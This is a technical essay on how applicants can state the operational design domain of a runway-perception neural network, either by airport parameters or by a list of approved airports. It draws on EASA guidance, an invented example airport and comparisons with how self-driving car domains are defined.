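# Stating an operational design domain for runway perception by airport parameters or by a list of approved airports

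## Runway perception and two ways to say which airports it covers

Runway perception is the task of finding a runway, or features such as its corners and painted markings, in images from a camera on an aircraft. A runway perception model is a machine-learned component that performs this task, usually a neural network trained on thousands of labelled images. It is mainly used in landing systems that guide an aircraft by camera. A company that wants a regulator to approve such a system (the applicant) must declare the conditions under which the model should work, including which airports it covers. The applicant can list those airports by name or state the properties an airport must have to be covered.

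Airliners can already land automatically. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a public dataset of runway images, gives reasons for adding a camera. The present equipment is expensive to install and maintain, and using it lowers the number of landings an airport can handle in an hour, so crews keep it for bad weather. In good visibility, a pilot still has to see the runway at a set distance. If airlines one day fly with a single pilot, that pilot may not manage every task of the final phase alone, and a camera could supply part of the guidance without slowing the airport down.

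### From image to position

Runway markings follow a largely standard pattern. A line called the landing threshold marks the start of the runway. A row of stripes, which engineers call the piano, usually comes next, followed by the runway's number. The aircraft aims for a point 300 metres past the threshold, between two painted rectangles.

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), the enlarged successor to the LARD dataset, describes a three-stage landing pipeline modelled on a design by the company Daedalean. In the detection stage, a neural network draws a box around the runway, and software crops the image to that box. In the keypoint stage, the system finds the runway's four corners and some of its contour lines inside the crop. The pose stage uses those points to calculate the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation relative to the runway). This stage can use ordinary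 geometry instead of machine learning.

A simplified calculation shows how the geometric stage depends on runway width. A camera with a focal length of f pixels renders an object of width W, at distance d, about fW/d pixels wide. A typical LARD 2.0 image is 1,024 pixels across and spans 60 degrees, so f is about 887. A runway 45 metres wide therefore appears fewer than 7 pixels wide from 6 kilometres away and about 143 pixels wide from 280 metres. Solving for d gives the distance, and at 6 kilometres an error of one pixel in the measured width changes the result by roughly 15 per cent. The true width of the runway matters just as much. If the software assumes 45 metres and the runway is 30 metres wide, the calculated distance is 50 per cent too large. A working system has more measurements than one width and can smooth its estimates over successive frames, so real errors should be smaller.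 Still, even this stage, which involves no learning, depends on facts about the airport.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes Daedalean's whole system in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The system tracks hard-surface runways by day in clear weather. The pilot picks one, and during the final descent the display shows the aircraft's position relative to that runway and its sideways and vertical deviation from the intended glide path. Neural networks find the runway in the image and compute its geometry from the cropped image, while conventional software performs the system's many other functions. The display is purely advisory, but EASA judges that the system could contribute to failures up to "Hazardous", one step below "Catastrophic" on aviation's severity scale.

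### Behaviour that comes from data

In conventional avionics, engineers write down what a function must do and then program it, so a reviewer can trace each requirement into the code. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues write in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that with machine learning, a statistical algorithm infers the intended behaviour from a body of data. Older runway detectors looked for straight edges, templates or textures with filters chosen by an expert, and a reviewer could at least guess from the filters which runways would cause trouble. A trained network has no line of code that deals with threshold markings or asphalt, only a large set of numerical weights that training adjusted until the outputs matched the labels.

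Two experiments by Bougacha and colleagues show how a detector's performance depends on its training data. They trained eleven detectors with the same architecture and settings, changing only the source of the training images. The detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on images from the other four sources. Nobody could have predicted this from the detector's specification, because all eleven detectors had the same one.

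In the other experiment, the researchers trained a detector to report a runway only when the aircraft was inside that runway's approach cone, the region of positions and attitudes from which they consider a landing realistic. In testing, it also found 4,632 of 8,178 runways for which the aircraft was somewhat outside the cone, although such runways were never targets in training. The limit it learned was therefore less sharp than the written one. This was harmless here because the detector found more runways, but nothing guarantees that the difference will always be harmless. Writing "runways at least 30 metres wide" does not make a model work at 30 metres or stop it from producing an answer at 20, so an applicant needs evidence that connects the written limit to the model's behaviour.

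EASA calls the work of supplying that evidence learning assurance. It consists of planned, systematic actions to show that a learned component meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust. These actions all depend on a statement of the conditions in question.

### Operational domain and operational design domain

EASA asks for that statement at two levels. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions under which the whole system should work as intended. The operational design domain (ODD) is the corresponding set for the machine-learned component. It consists of parameters, each with a range and a distribution of values, and the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Aviation engineers have long recorded operating conditions for whole systems, but EASA considers those records too coarse for choosing and checking training data, so it added the ODD.

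When refining a system's OD into a model's ODD, Kaakai and colleagues allow the ODD to be the same as the OD, smaller (to keep to what is feasible), or larger (to leave a margin for robustness). They illustrate the smaller case with a component used during take-off, whose domain runs from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little training data on take-offs below sea level, so the model's domain starts at zero feet. The rest of the system then has to handle the lower altitudes.

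In the Daedalean example, the main OD parameters are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The ODD adds at least brightness and contrast, because the camera's images vary in both. Of all these parameters, only glide slope describes an airport. The only other references to airports are the words "hard-surface runways" and a mention of flight over "a given region of the world". This is little detail for a component whose input is a picture of the airport. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a tabular format for them. The rules are still changing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the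 Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving toward domain-specific requirements.

An invented example illustrates the refinement. Dunmarrow is a small airport on a peat moor in northern Europe. Its runway 24 (so numbered because aircraft land on it heading roughly 240 degrees, towards the south-west) has an asphalt surface 30 metres wide, piano-key markings at the threshold and an approach slope of 3.5 degrees. A straight canal runs beside it, 200 metres away. The ranges in the table are also invented.

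| Operational domain (whole system) | Operational design domain (model) | At Dunmarrow 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-surface runway | Asphalt or concrete, 30 to 60 m wide, with a piano; a minimum contrast between the runway and the ground beside it | 30 m of dark asphalt on dark peat, so contrast is low after rain |
| Daylight | Limits on image brightness and on the sun's angle to the camera | On winter afternoons the low sun is almost straight ahead |
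| Approach slope of 2.5 to 3.5 degrees | Viewing angles of 2 to 4 degrees, since aircraft stray above and below the slope | An aircraft half a degree too high sees the runway at 4 degrees |

The model's range of angles is wider than the system's range of slopes, which is what Kaakai and colleagues mean by a robustness margin. The contrast limit would probably have to vary with distance, because a faint runway is easier to find when it is 143 pixels wide than when it is 7 pixels wide. The canal is not in the table.

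### A list and a rule

An approved-airport list defines the domain by naming each airport in it. If the list is a₁ to aₙ, the applicant makes n separate claims, one for each airport, that the model works there under the stated light and weather conditions. Someone can check every claim by visiting the airport and testing the model there.

A parametric domain identifies runways by their properties. An airport parameter is one such property with its allowed values, for example "width from 30 to 60 metres", and a membership test is the procedure for deciding from available records whether a runway meets every parameter. The applicant makes a single claim, that the model works at every runway that passes the membership test. This includes runways the project team does not know about and runways not yet built. The claim is false if the model fails at even one runway that passes the test.

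The two approaches differ in practice, even though the applicant could turn the parameters into a list by running the membership test over a global airport database. That list would be correct only for the day it was made, and it would come without test results. An approved-airport list is valuable because each airport on it has been checked.

Suppose the applicant has a list of 40 airports and Dunmarrow is not on it. The crew may not use the system there, even if one of the 40 has a runway that is identical in every measurable respect. To add Dunmarrow, the applicant must collect images or fly approaches there, show that the model performs well enough, and have the list amended. Those tests would expose the model to the canal even if nobody had considered canals a problem. If the model sometimes draws its box around the canal instead of the runway, the applicant has a fair chance of finding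 out before the system is used there on passenger flights.

Now suppose that the domain is parametric and uses the values in the table. Dunmarrow 24 passes, so the crew may use the system there from the first day, in any light and weather that the domain allows, even if nobody has visited the airport. The applicant must show the regulator that the records of Dunmarrow's width, markings and slope are correct, that the tests at other airports support a conclusion about this combination of values, and that the parameters include every airport property that makes a real difference to the model. Because of the canal, the last condition may not be met. EASA and Kaakai and colleagues both use the word novelty for data that fall inside an ODD as written but would fall outside it if a missing parameter were added. If the model fails because of the canal, images of Dunmarrow are novelties, and the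 missing parameter is something like "no long straight feature parallel to the runway".

A list also requires the applicant to make inferences, because tests at Dunmarrow take place on particular days and approval then covers years of landings. Runways can change in that time. When Bougacha and colleagues corrected a public database of runway corners, they found errors of typically a few metres, and larger ones where maintenance crews had repainted the markings. A repainted runway stays on a list until somebody removes it, whereas a runway that loses its piano markings drops out of a parametric domain as soon as the records show the loss. Still, predicting next month's performance at Dunmarrow from last month's tests there requires a much smaller inference than predicting it from tests at 40 other airports, since the asphalt, the moor and the canal are all still there.

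How much longer depends on which airports supplied the data. EASA defines generalisation as good performance on unseen data that come "from the same distribution as the training data set". A new picture of a familiar runway easily meets that condition, but a picture of an unfamiliar runway meets it only if the airports in the data resemble those in the domain in the ways that affect the model. Ducoffe and colleagues therefore made detecting runways never seen in training a separate task, with training images from 16 airports and synthetic test images from 40. LARD 2.0 goes further and reserves about half of its airports for testing. However, all 260 are among the world's 300 busiest, excluding those with poor satellite imagery. The only marking a runway needed for inclusion was a piano (the stripes at the threshold), which Dunmarrow 24 has. A good score on the reserved half would be evidence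 about busy, well-photographed airports, and Dunmarrow is neither busy nor well photographed.

An applicant who chooses a list can test every airport on it, but each airport requires a new round of work. A manufacturer that wants to serve 500 airports needs 500 sets of results. A crew that diverts to an unlisted airport can't use the system there, perhaps when it would help most. An applicant who chooses a parametric domain does the work once and can serve every airport that qualifies, but the approval rests on an inference about airports that supplied no data, and a property missing from the parameters can undermine that inference without anyone noticing. How can an applicant write the parameters, and what evidence must support them, before it is reasonable to rely on the model at an airport that supplied no data?

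## What EASA's guidance asks of the domain and the data

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, is the closest thing to an official answer in Europe. It covers Level 1 systems, which assist a person who makes the decisions, and Level 2 systems, which can act under a person's oversight. The paper sets numbered objectives for applicants, many of them with "anticipated means of compliance", which are early suggestions for meeting the objective. The objectives are not binding, but EASA can apply them in an individual approval project. Eight of the objectives are relevant to the choice of airports.

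| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the ODD and trace them to the OD |
| DA-04 | Set quality requirements for the data, including completeness, representativeness and independence |
| DA-07 | Validate those parameters and requirements, with a review by experts |
| DM-06 | Divide the data into separate training, validation and test sets |
| DM-07 | Verify that the data meet the requirements |
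| LM-04 | State a numerical limit on how far performance on new data may differ from performance in development |
| LM-14 | Check that limit with the test set |
| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD was appropriate and that the test set covers all of it |

EASA wrote these eight for every use of machine learning in aviation, from air traffic control to corrosion inspection. None of them mentions airports, so an applicant has to work out how each one applies to runway perception.

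### Choosing and reviewing the parameters

An applicant starts with the OD of the whole system, which EASA expects to include "geographical aspects or weather conditions". The geographical part could be a region, a list of airports or a type of runway. Under DA-03, the applicant then refines the OD into the ODD and records where each parameter came from. In the Dunmarrow example, "asphalt or concrete, 30 to 60 m wide" in the ODD comes from "hard-surface runway" in the OD. The ODD also sets a minimum contrast between the runway and the ground beside it, which has no counterpart in the OD. EASA allows such additions, and its own examples concern the sensor, such as blur from a vibrating camera.

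A rule excluding runways with a long straight feature beside them would be another addition. Because it does not trace to anything in the OD, EASA would call it a derived requirement. The applicant would have to validate it and pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system (objectives DA-08 and DA-09). This is sensible because someone has to decide how the crew or the software will know that a runway has such a feature, such as the canal at Dunmarrow.

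An approved-airport list also fits DA-03, because the applicant can define a parameter called "airport" with 40 allowed values, one for each airport on the list. However, EASA wants parameter definitions to come from "relevant industry standards", which suits runway widths and markings better than one company's choice of airports.

For parameters that are hard to express as numbers, EASA recommends "a semantic approach", especially in computer vision. This presumably means defining them by what a person would recognise in the scene. It is easy to see whether a threshold has piano markings, but harder to say whether a runway lies in "open country". A definition of "open country" is of little use unless two people looking at the same photograph of Dunmarrow give the same answer.

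Under DA-07, EASA expects experts to check whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies on each other are correct and complete, so these experts might notice that the canal is missing. EASA asks for experts in integrating the affected system and in developing the machine-learned component. An avionics engineer can judge whether viewing angles of 2 to 4 degrees leave enough margin, and a machine-learning engineer can judge whether the contrast limit should vary with distance. Neither job requires much knowledge of how airports differ, so an applicant with a parametric domain would do well to add a pilot or an airport surveyor.

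EASA also expects the applicant to revise the ODD repeatedly during training, and suggests that the revisions could stop once the model reaches its required performance. Stopping then is risky if the domain includes airports that supplied no data, because the model can reach that performance on the dataset without encountering features found only at those airports, such as a canal.

### Keeping the test data separate

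Developers use the training set to adjust the model's weights and the validation set to choose between versions. They should use the test set only for the final evaluation. EASA says the test set for safety-related applications should have "no common data point" with the other two.

Taken literally, this condition is weak for camera images. A camera taking ten pictures a second produces nearly identical neighbouring frames. A developer could put every second frame in the training set and the rest in the test set without sharing a single data point, and the test would show very little about new conditions. Separating the data by landing is stricter, by runway stricter again, and by airport stricter still, because two runways at one airport often share their surroundings. EASA leaves the applicant to set the level of independence under DA-04, with tougher requirements for more critical systems.

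A list makes it hard to hold out whole airports, because EASA asks for the training, validation and test sets each to be complete and representative. If "airport" is a parameter with 40 values, complete training and test sets both have images from all 40 airports. The model is then tested only on airports it was trained on, using images from different days. This is reasonable for a list, since the model will only be used at those 40 airports.

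With a parametric domain, the training, validation and test sets can each be complete even if they come from different airports. For example, if the test set needs narrow asphalt runways with steep approaches, these can be different runways from the ones in the training set. The applicant can therefore hold out whole airports, provided that each required combination of values occurs at three or more airports, one for each set. Rare combinations may occur at fewer than three.

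DA-04 also covers the facts recorded about each airport. For every type of data that represents a parameter, EASA asks for requirements on accuracy, resolution, traceable origin and timeliness. A recorded width of 45 metres would put Dunmarrow's images in the wrong class. EASA defines timeliness as confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use, so an applicant would need to date both the photographs and the airport records and say how old either may be.

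### Complete and representative data

To check completeness under DM-07, EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes, with one dimension for each parameter, and counting the data points in each box. To check representativeness, it suggests using standard statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, to compare a parameter's distribution in the dataset with the one expected in operation.

The expected distribution is not obvious for airports. Suppose 1,000 runways pass the membership test and 50 of them receive 90% of the landings. A dataset sampled in proportion to landings would take 90% of its images from those 50 runways, while one that sampled every runway equally would take 5%. The first gives a better estimate of how often the system will fail across all flights. The second better fits a parametric domain, which covers quiet runways such as Dunmarrow's as fully as busy ones. EASA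 asks for "the right distribution" but does not specify which of these to use.

For images, EASA warns that checks on altitude, brightness and similar parameters "might be too shallow" because "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images." In a picture taken from several kilometres away, the runway is only a few pixels wide, so nearly all of the picture is background. If EASA is right, no set of airport parameters can fully describe the images the model receives.

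This still allows a parametric domain. The parameters can leave out a property of the background if the model's performance does not depend on it. The applicant then needs evidence of this from tests at airports whose backgrounds differ in many ways, including ways nobody has named.

One of EASA's suggestions is a distribution discriminator, a function that takes a set of images and returns the probability that they belong to the intended distribution. It should give high values for images from the distribution and low values for others, and checking this requires no labels. A team could photograph a few approaches to Dunmarrow and run the discriminator on the pictures. A low value would be a useful warning, but a high value would be less informative because the function might respond to colour and texture and miss the canal. The team would also need to visit Dunmarrow or find somebody else's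 pictures of it, and a parametric domain is supposed to make the visit unnecessary.

MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), an EU-funded research project for EASA, tested methods of this kind. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues summarised the project's two years of work in *MLEAP* in May 2024. They reviewed more than 80 references and identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. They then tried the most promising methods on small practice datasets, on larger ones they knew well, and finally on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. None of the tasks involved runways, but finding damage, like runway perception, required judging image data.

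None of the methods that Belkacem and colleagues tested could isolate even some of the fifteen factors. They call the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and say it needs rigorous expert analysis. They found no single tool sufficient, but still consider the methods useful for structuring an assessment. EASA already had MLEAP's earlier results when it wrote the concept paper, and it takes much the same position there. It says that applicants must assess completeness case by case with several methods, and that most cases need extensive expert judgement.

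EASA had expected the final report to supply criteria for how and when to use each method. Belkacem and colleagues instead offer a selection grid that they describe as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. An applicant therefore has no official pass mark, such as a number of airports or a share of boxes filled, and must propose and defend one.

The most practical advice here for a runway project is to check the data against both the ODD and the trained model's errors. The team can use the ODD to decide in advance what to collect, for example more asphalt runways 30 metres wide. The model's errors then show where the collection was inadequate. If they cluster at runways with a road alongside, the team can gather data on more such runways or add a parameter to the ODD that excludes them. But the team can only find this problem if some airport in the data has such a road.

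### Claims about new runways

Under LM-04, the applicant provides a generalisation bound, which means that, with at least a chosen probability, the gap between performance in development and in operation is smaller than a chosen amount. EASA acknowledges that bounds calculated from a model's complexity are often too loose to be useful for large neural networks. Bounds calculated from test results avoid this problem but need a large test set.

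If an applicant draws images at random from 40 airports, the bound covers only new images from those 40, however many images there are. For the bound to apply to Dunmarrow, the applicant has to treat the airports themselves as the sample, which reduces the sample size from the number of images to 40. LM-14 requires the applicant to check the bound against the test set, but a test set of familiar runways cannot confirm that the bound holds for unfamiliar ones.

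Under DM-08, near the end of the work, the applicant reassesses the ODD and confirms that the test set covers all of it. Under a related objective, LM-16, the performance evaluation should cover all pairs of ODD parameters. With a list of 40 airports and five classes of weather, that could mean results for 200 pairs of airport and weather. With a parametric domain, the applicant would need results for narrow runways with steep approaches, narrow runways in haze, and so on. Even if the tests cover every pair, they might not include Dunmarrow's full combination of width, slope, dark surface and low sun.

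The reassessment also gives the applicant another chance to find a missing parameter. If two airports fall in the same class for every parameter, but the model does well at one and badly at the other in similar light and weather, something outside the ODD probably explains the difference. The applicant can see this only by reporting results for each airport separately.

### EASA's own landing example

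EASA applies many of its objectives to Daedalean's landing system, relying on a 2020 report it wrote with the company and a 2022 report by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system's input is a 512 by 512 pixel colour image from a specific camera on the aircraft's nose. The DA-03 entry contains the eight parameters already listed, from altitude to contrast. Only glide slope concerns the airport.

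EASA lists the operating parameters "on the frame level", so each one describes a single picture. This explains why the list contains so little about airports. Altitude, distance and light change during a flight or between flights, but a runway's width and markings stay the same through thousands of frames. A team could cover the range of nearly every parameter in the entry by flying repeatedly to only one runway, in different weather and at different hours. Even glide slope would vary a little as the aircraft strayed from its path.

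In the entry for DM-06, the developers guard against this by splitting the data by runway and by landing, so that the validation or test set would not contain "only runways that have been trained on". That wording still allows a mixture of seen and unseen runways, which is why it matters that EASA also points to separate results for each. Suppose a model finds the runway in 98 per cent of images from familiar runways and 80 per cent from unfamiliar ones. If nine-tenths of the test images show familiar runways, the combined score is 96.2 per cent, which hides the 80 per cent that matters for Dunmarrow.

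Other entries show more of the evidence EASA has in mind. People marked the four corners of the runway in every image, and others checked a statistical sample of the marks. Independent groups prepared the test data, which the developers couldn't see. To check completeness, the team reviewed the parameters against the requirements and added a discriminator that uses ODIN, a published method for spotting images unlike the training data. The robustness analysis included saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output. At Dunmarrow, such a map might show the network responding to the canal.

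The DA-03 entry describes only part of the domain. EASA refers readers to the two earlier reports for the OD and the intended operations. It also notes that those projects did not set out complete requirements, which would be central to a real assessment. The eight parameters are part of a demonstration, so copying them alone would not be enough for an applicant.

Even so, the example assumes a parametric argument. Daedalean's system recognises "hard-surface runways", a type of runway, and testing on unseen runways makes sense only if the model will be used at runways that supplied no training data. EASA does not say that an applicant must argue this way. The system in the example receives GPS data, so a more cautious applicant could have the software compare the aircraft's position with a list of approved airports and withhold guidance everywhere else. EASA's objectives would still apply,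 but coverage would be easier to prove and the resulting claim would be much narrower.

### Rules in preparation, and the American approach

EASA published its proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) described the notice as the first of two stages, open for comment for three months. A second notice, planned for 2026, will bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA based the work on Issue 02, according to the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, so the objectives above are a reasonable guide to what applicants will face.

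Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the proposal initially restricts how critical an AI system may be and prevents continuous learning in safety-related systems. A model that performs poorly at Dunmarrow will therefore not learn from landing there, and can improve only when the developer trains a new version and gets it approved. Issue 02 already excludes learned components at the two strictest of aviation's assurance levels, A and B. EASA's own example may be excluded for now, since engineers normally assign level B to functions whose failure would be Hazardous.

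In June 2026 the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). An error about which airports are inside the domain would be more dangerous in those operations, because no pilot on board could look out of the window and correct it. In September, EASA (2026) presented a paper to aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that suggested questions to ask applicants early on, including where the boundaries of the operational domain lie and what the system should not be used for. An applicant with a list of approved airports can answer both by pointing to the list, but one with a parametric domain needs a membership test that clearly establishes whether an airport is inside or outside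 it.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three engineers from helicopter and avionics companies, describes EASA's approach as standards first and the FAA's as applications first. The FAA settles new questions project by project in documents called issue papers. An early case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a low-risk function. Collins described the network's ODD, training data and test results, and the FAA and Collins agreed on what would count as compliance. The network's inputs are presumably a modest set of numbers, so the agreement gives little help with photographs of airports.

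The FAA has told industry that the data must cover "the domain of valid values for the input", which is close to EASA's idea of completeness. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that a joint industry standard in preparation puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. The FAA defines a model's intended behaviour as its output for inputs inside the ODD, and its unintended behaviour as its output for inputs outside it. If the model draws its box around the canal at Dunmarrow, an applicant whose list omits Dunmarrow can reply that the airport was never in the domain. If the domain is instead defined by parameters that Dunmarrow meets, the same box is a failure of the intended function, and the applicant has to answer for it.

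## How automated driving chose between mapped areas and road attributes

Makers of self-driving cars have faced the same choice as the runway applicant, and regulators have accepted both options. A robotaxi company can apply for a permit to drive in an area marked on a map, much as a landing-system company can apply for approval at 40 named airports. A carmaker can instead seek approval for every road with certain attributes, such as a barrier between opposing traffic. Companies have used both forms long enough to reveal some of their weaknesses.

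### A definition that allows both forms

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from automated driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in J3016, the standard that also sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system drives by itself, but a person must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no person as long as it stays within its ODD, and a Level 5 system works everywhere.

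BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from Britain's standards body, quotes SAE's definition of an ODD as the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on geography, weather and time of day, as well as traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives an example based on road attributes, a feature for access-controlled freeways in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. Its example based on geography is a driverless vehicle that operates only within a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

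SAE's definition covers the whole driving system, so it corresponds to what EASA calls the OD. SAE has no separate term for the refined conditions of a learned component, so a runway applicant who borrows a format from driving will still have to add the image-level parameters that EASA expects, such as brightness and contrast. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) makes a separate criticism, that SAE does not define an operational domain or relate it to the ODD. It argues that the standards committees' "ODD taxonomy" actually describes the attributes of the operational domain.

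Two later standards, BSI's PAS 1883 (2020) and the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 34503 (2023), arrange the attributes under three main branches. Scenery covers the road and everything fixed to it, environmental conditions cover weather and light, and dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle's own motion. According to *Road Vehicles*, iTeh Standards' summary of ISO 34503, the ISO standard sets requirements for the hierarchy of attributes and for the format of a definition, mainly for Levels 3 and 4. The table gives an invented statement in this style for a low-speed motorway feature.

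| Branch | Attribute | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Include motorways with a barrier between directions |
| Scenery | Lane markings | Include solid or broken lines visible on both sides |
| Scenery | Temporary structures | Exclude road works |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | Include up to 4 mm per hour |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Include daylight only |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | Include 0 to 60 km/h |
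| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Include motor vehicles; exclude pedestrians and cyclists |

PAS 1883 treats a geofenced area as an attribute of the scenery, so an operational design domain stated by attributes can also include a mapped area. The equivalent for runway perception would be a parameter "airport" with 40 allowed values.

The statement does not mention tunnels, so it also needs a rule for anything it leaves out. Under a permissive rule, anything unmentioned is allowed, and the feature may drive through tunnels that nobody tested. Under a restrictive rule, anything unmentioned is forbidden, and the statement must list everything acceptable on a motorway, including lamp posts. At Dunmarrow, the permissive rule would put the canal beside runway 24 inside the domain because nobody thought of canals. Under the restrictive rule, an applicant might write "ground beside the runway: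 grass, moor or bare soil", and the canal would exclude Dunmarrow until somebody had considered it. The restrictive rule is safer, but it works only if the airport's records show the canal.

### Four systems on public roads

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) limits the California service mainly by a map with shaded areas in the north and south of the state. The listed attributes rule out driverless operation only when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. They allow it on freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit and every hour, in all rain and fog.

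Two state agencies have a say in that map. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the domain, and the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, approves a passenger safety plan. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* describes the area before November 2025 as the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south. The DMV then approved a much larger area that includes Sacramento and San Diego. Two months later, in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), Waymo asked the commission to approve a safety plan for the larger area. Waymo changed only the map in the domain description that the DMV had approved in March 2025.

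Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable to new environments", but it still validates performance in each new area before it removes the driver. It does not rely on road attributes alone, even though it has far more operating experience than any runway applicant is likely to have.

California also requires evidence from within the declared domain. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles are designed so that they cannot drive themselves outside that domain. For most cars, a first permit requires at least 50,000 test miles throughout the domain. An amendment requires at least 25,000 miles and an updated safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe.

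The DMV treats heavy trucks differently. Their manufacturers must test for 500,000 miles under a permit that requires a driver on board and another 500,000 under a driverless permit. They may drive up to 400,000 miles of each total in other jurisdictions, and the DMV asks for a summary of testing in a domain that is "the same or comparable". The remaining 100,000 must be driven in the intended domain in California. In effect, the DMV accepts testing in places with similar attributes for up to four-fifths of the mileage and requires local testing for the rest.

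General Motors' Super Cruise is a Level 2 system for hands-free driving on highways. It works only on roads that the company has mapped in detail, and a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. The map is in effect a long list of approved roads, and the car checks its position against it. General Motors extends the list by mapping more roads and sending the new map to its cars. No US authority approves each addition, because carmakers there certify their own vehicles and the federal regulator acts mainly through investigations and recalls.

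UN Regulation 157 is the clearest example of a boundary defined by road attributes. It covers automated lane keeping systems, Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's supervision. According to UNECE, the United Nations commission responsible for the regulation, a driver can activate such a system only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic by design. The first version also capped the speed at 60 km/h. The regulation took effect on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties to it. A national authority tests and approves each vehicle type against the regulation, but no authority has to approve each motorway.

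An amendment in 2022 raised the speed cap to 130 km/h. This extended the possible domain on every qualifying road at once, whereas Waymo has to extend its domain area by area. A car still has to know which road it is on, and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which Germany approved under the regulation in 2021, uses a detailed map for this. Road attributes define the domain, and the car uses the map to check whether it is inside that domain.

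Tesla sells supervised driving software that drivers can switch on almost anywhere in the countries where it is available. The driver decides whether a road is suitable and has to correct the system's mistakes. EVKX's *Operational Design Domain* explains that a Level 2 feature can work across a broad road network because the person watching the road compensates for many of its limitations. This supervision does not always prevent crashes. In 2016, a Tesla running an earlier system, Autopilot, hit a truck crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot could operate on roads for which it was not designed, and recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable conditions.

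| System | Boundary | Who checks it | How it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo in California | An area on a map, with few other limits | The DMV and the Public Utilities Commission | The company validates a new area and seeks an amendment |
| Super Cruise | Highways the company has mapped | General Motors, subject to federal recalls | The company maps more roads |
| Systems under UN Regulation 157 | Road attributes and a speed cap | A national approval authority | The parties amend the regulation, and manufacturers seek approval for the new limits |
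| Tesla's supervised software | Almost none by place | The driver | The company updates the software |

The role of the human explains part of the pattern. Waymo has nobody on board to correct a mistake, and it names the places where it drives. Tesla relies on an attentive driver and lets that driver choose the road. Super Cruise fits less well, because General Motors restricts it to mapped roads even though its driver must also pay attention. Daedalean's landing display is advisory, so its pilot's role is roughly that of a Level 2 driver. By that standard, a domain without named airports looks reasonable for the display, but less so for a system that lands the aircraft without pilot supervision.

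### The closed lanes on Route 101

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). From early April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway work zones during planned closures more than a dozen times in California and Arizona. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May. A recall followed in June, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026), a Reuters report. After updating the software, Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

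The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* recounts that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV restricted Waymo's permit, barring its driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who attributed the restriction to "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo, which reported no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. To return to California's freeways, it must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and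 other hazards.

The stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame was on Waymo's map before, during and after the closure, but the closure changed the road's attributes in ways the cars could not handle. Waymo's written attributes did not clearly exclude the closure either, since they include freeways and do not mention construction. Waymo's phrase "accessible for ride-hailing" could be read to exclude a closed lane, but a car that misses the closure signs cannot apply that test.

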